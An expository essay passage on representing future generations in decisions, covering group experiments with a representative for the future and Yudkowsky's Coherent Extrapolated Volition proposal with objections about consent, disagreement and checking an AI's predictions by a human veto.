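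In some groups of three, researchers assigned one member to negotiate for future generations. Sixty per cent of these groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member.

That is a large effect for a cheap change, but a sustainable policy has to survive many generations in a row. If each group decides independently, the chance that five in succession choose the sustainable option is:

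0.28⁵ ≈ 0.002 without a representative

0.60⁵ ≈ 0.08 with one

The representative makes an unbroken run about 45 times as likely, and it still fails more than nine times in ten.

The effect has not appeared everywhere. In field experiments in Bangladesh by Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, most groups in the city chose the unsustainable option even when one member represented the future. More groups chose the sustainable option when everyone first imagined being in the next generation, said what they would ask of the present one, and then returned to their own position to decide. In other studies, participants discussed policy instead of dividing money. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, residents who planned as though they were living in 2060 set different priorities from those who planned as themselves. Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term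 policies in multifaceted rice production*, had consumers consider rice policy from the perspective of people in 2050. Participants in discussions like these gave up nothing, so the results are weaker evidence that people will make sacrifices.

These experiments show that people give future interests more weight when somebody in the room has the job of mentioning them, although some participants may have chosen the sustainable option because they could guess what the researchers hoped to see. None of the experiments tests whether the representatives are right about what future people want. In the game, the representatives can hardly be wrong, because the next group obviously wants more money.

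### Coherent extrapolated volition

A negotiator for the future can only argue with the people who decide, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed a system that would itself act on a prediction of what humanity would want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what goal people should give an AI much more capable than they are. If programmers wrote their own values into it, they would probably leave something out or get something wrong, and people in later centuries might have to live with the mistake.

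Yudkowsky starts with a man who chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. The man's decision is for A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. John Stuart Mill's man on the unstable bridge is in the same position. Yudkowsky then extends the idea well beyond correcting one mistaken belief. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together", as LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him.

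This is the "extrapolated" part. "Coherent" means the AI would act only where these predicted wishes agree. Where they conflict, or the AI can't predict them with confidence, it would leave people's options open. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to hold back than to act, much as British transplant practice gives more weight to a no than to a yes.

The proposal differs from presuming one person's consent in more than scale. A doctor who gives an unconscious woman blood is predicting that the woman herself would agree. If an AI acts because 95 per cent of humanity would agree on reflection, about 400 million people would not, and the others can't consent for them. The doctor also takes her patient's values as they are, whereas under Yudkowsky's conditions the AI would predict what people would want if their knowledge, character and history were different. And the patient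 can complain when she wakes up, but nobody can ever ask this wiser humanity whether the AI is following its wishes.

People who don't yet exist have no volition to extrapolate, so the AI would start with the volition of those now living. Future people would count only as much as the living would care about them on reflection. That is probably quite a lot, but this approach makes the present generation a guardian for all later ones.

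A common objection is that reflection may not lead people to agree. Someone who thinks longer about animals may become a vegetarian, while someone else may become more certain that animals exist for human use. Yudkowsky replies that the AI should then not act on that question. This is a reasonable answer, but if people disagree about most things that matter, the AI will do very little.

The result may also depend on how the AI extrapolates. A person who studies economics before history might end up with different politics from one who studies history first, and the phrase "if they knew more" doesn't specify an order. The AI could try many orders and act only on the conclusions they all produce. That would make it more reliable but leave it with even less to act on.

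Dworkin would object that nobody has agreed to any of this. The best reply, from Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), is that if programmers don't have the AI find out what people would want on reflection, they have to choose a moral theory for it themselves, and nobody has agreed to that either. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished defending the procedure as a fair way to begin from promising that everyone would like the world it produced, and admitted that his essay had mixed the two up. Tarleton's reply shows that Yudkowsky's proposal may be fairer than its rivals, but not that predicting what people would want amounts to having their permission.

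Checking the prediction is harder still. Yudkowsky suggested that a human might look at the outcome before it took effect, with the power to veto it but not to change it. If the outcome horrifies her, either the AI has made a terrible mistake, or she is reacting as a medieval bishop might to a modern city, and the people who knew more would have approved. She can't tell which without knowing what they know. A veto still makes sense, because wrongly stopping the AI would usually be easier to fix than wrongly letting it go ahead.

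According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and he thought an ordinary programmer who tried to implement it would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He later defended a version of it as a goal for people who already knew how to make a very powerful AI do what they intended, but he recommended limited tasks for the first AIs of that kind.
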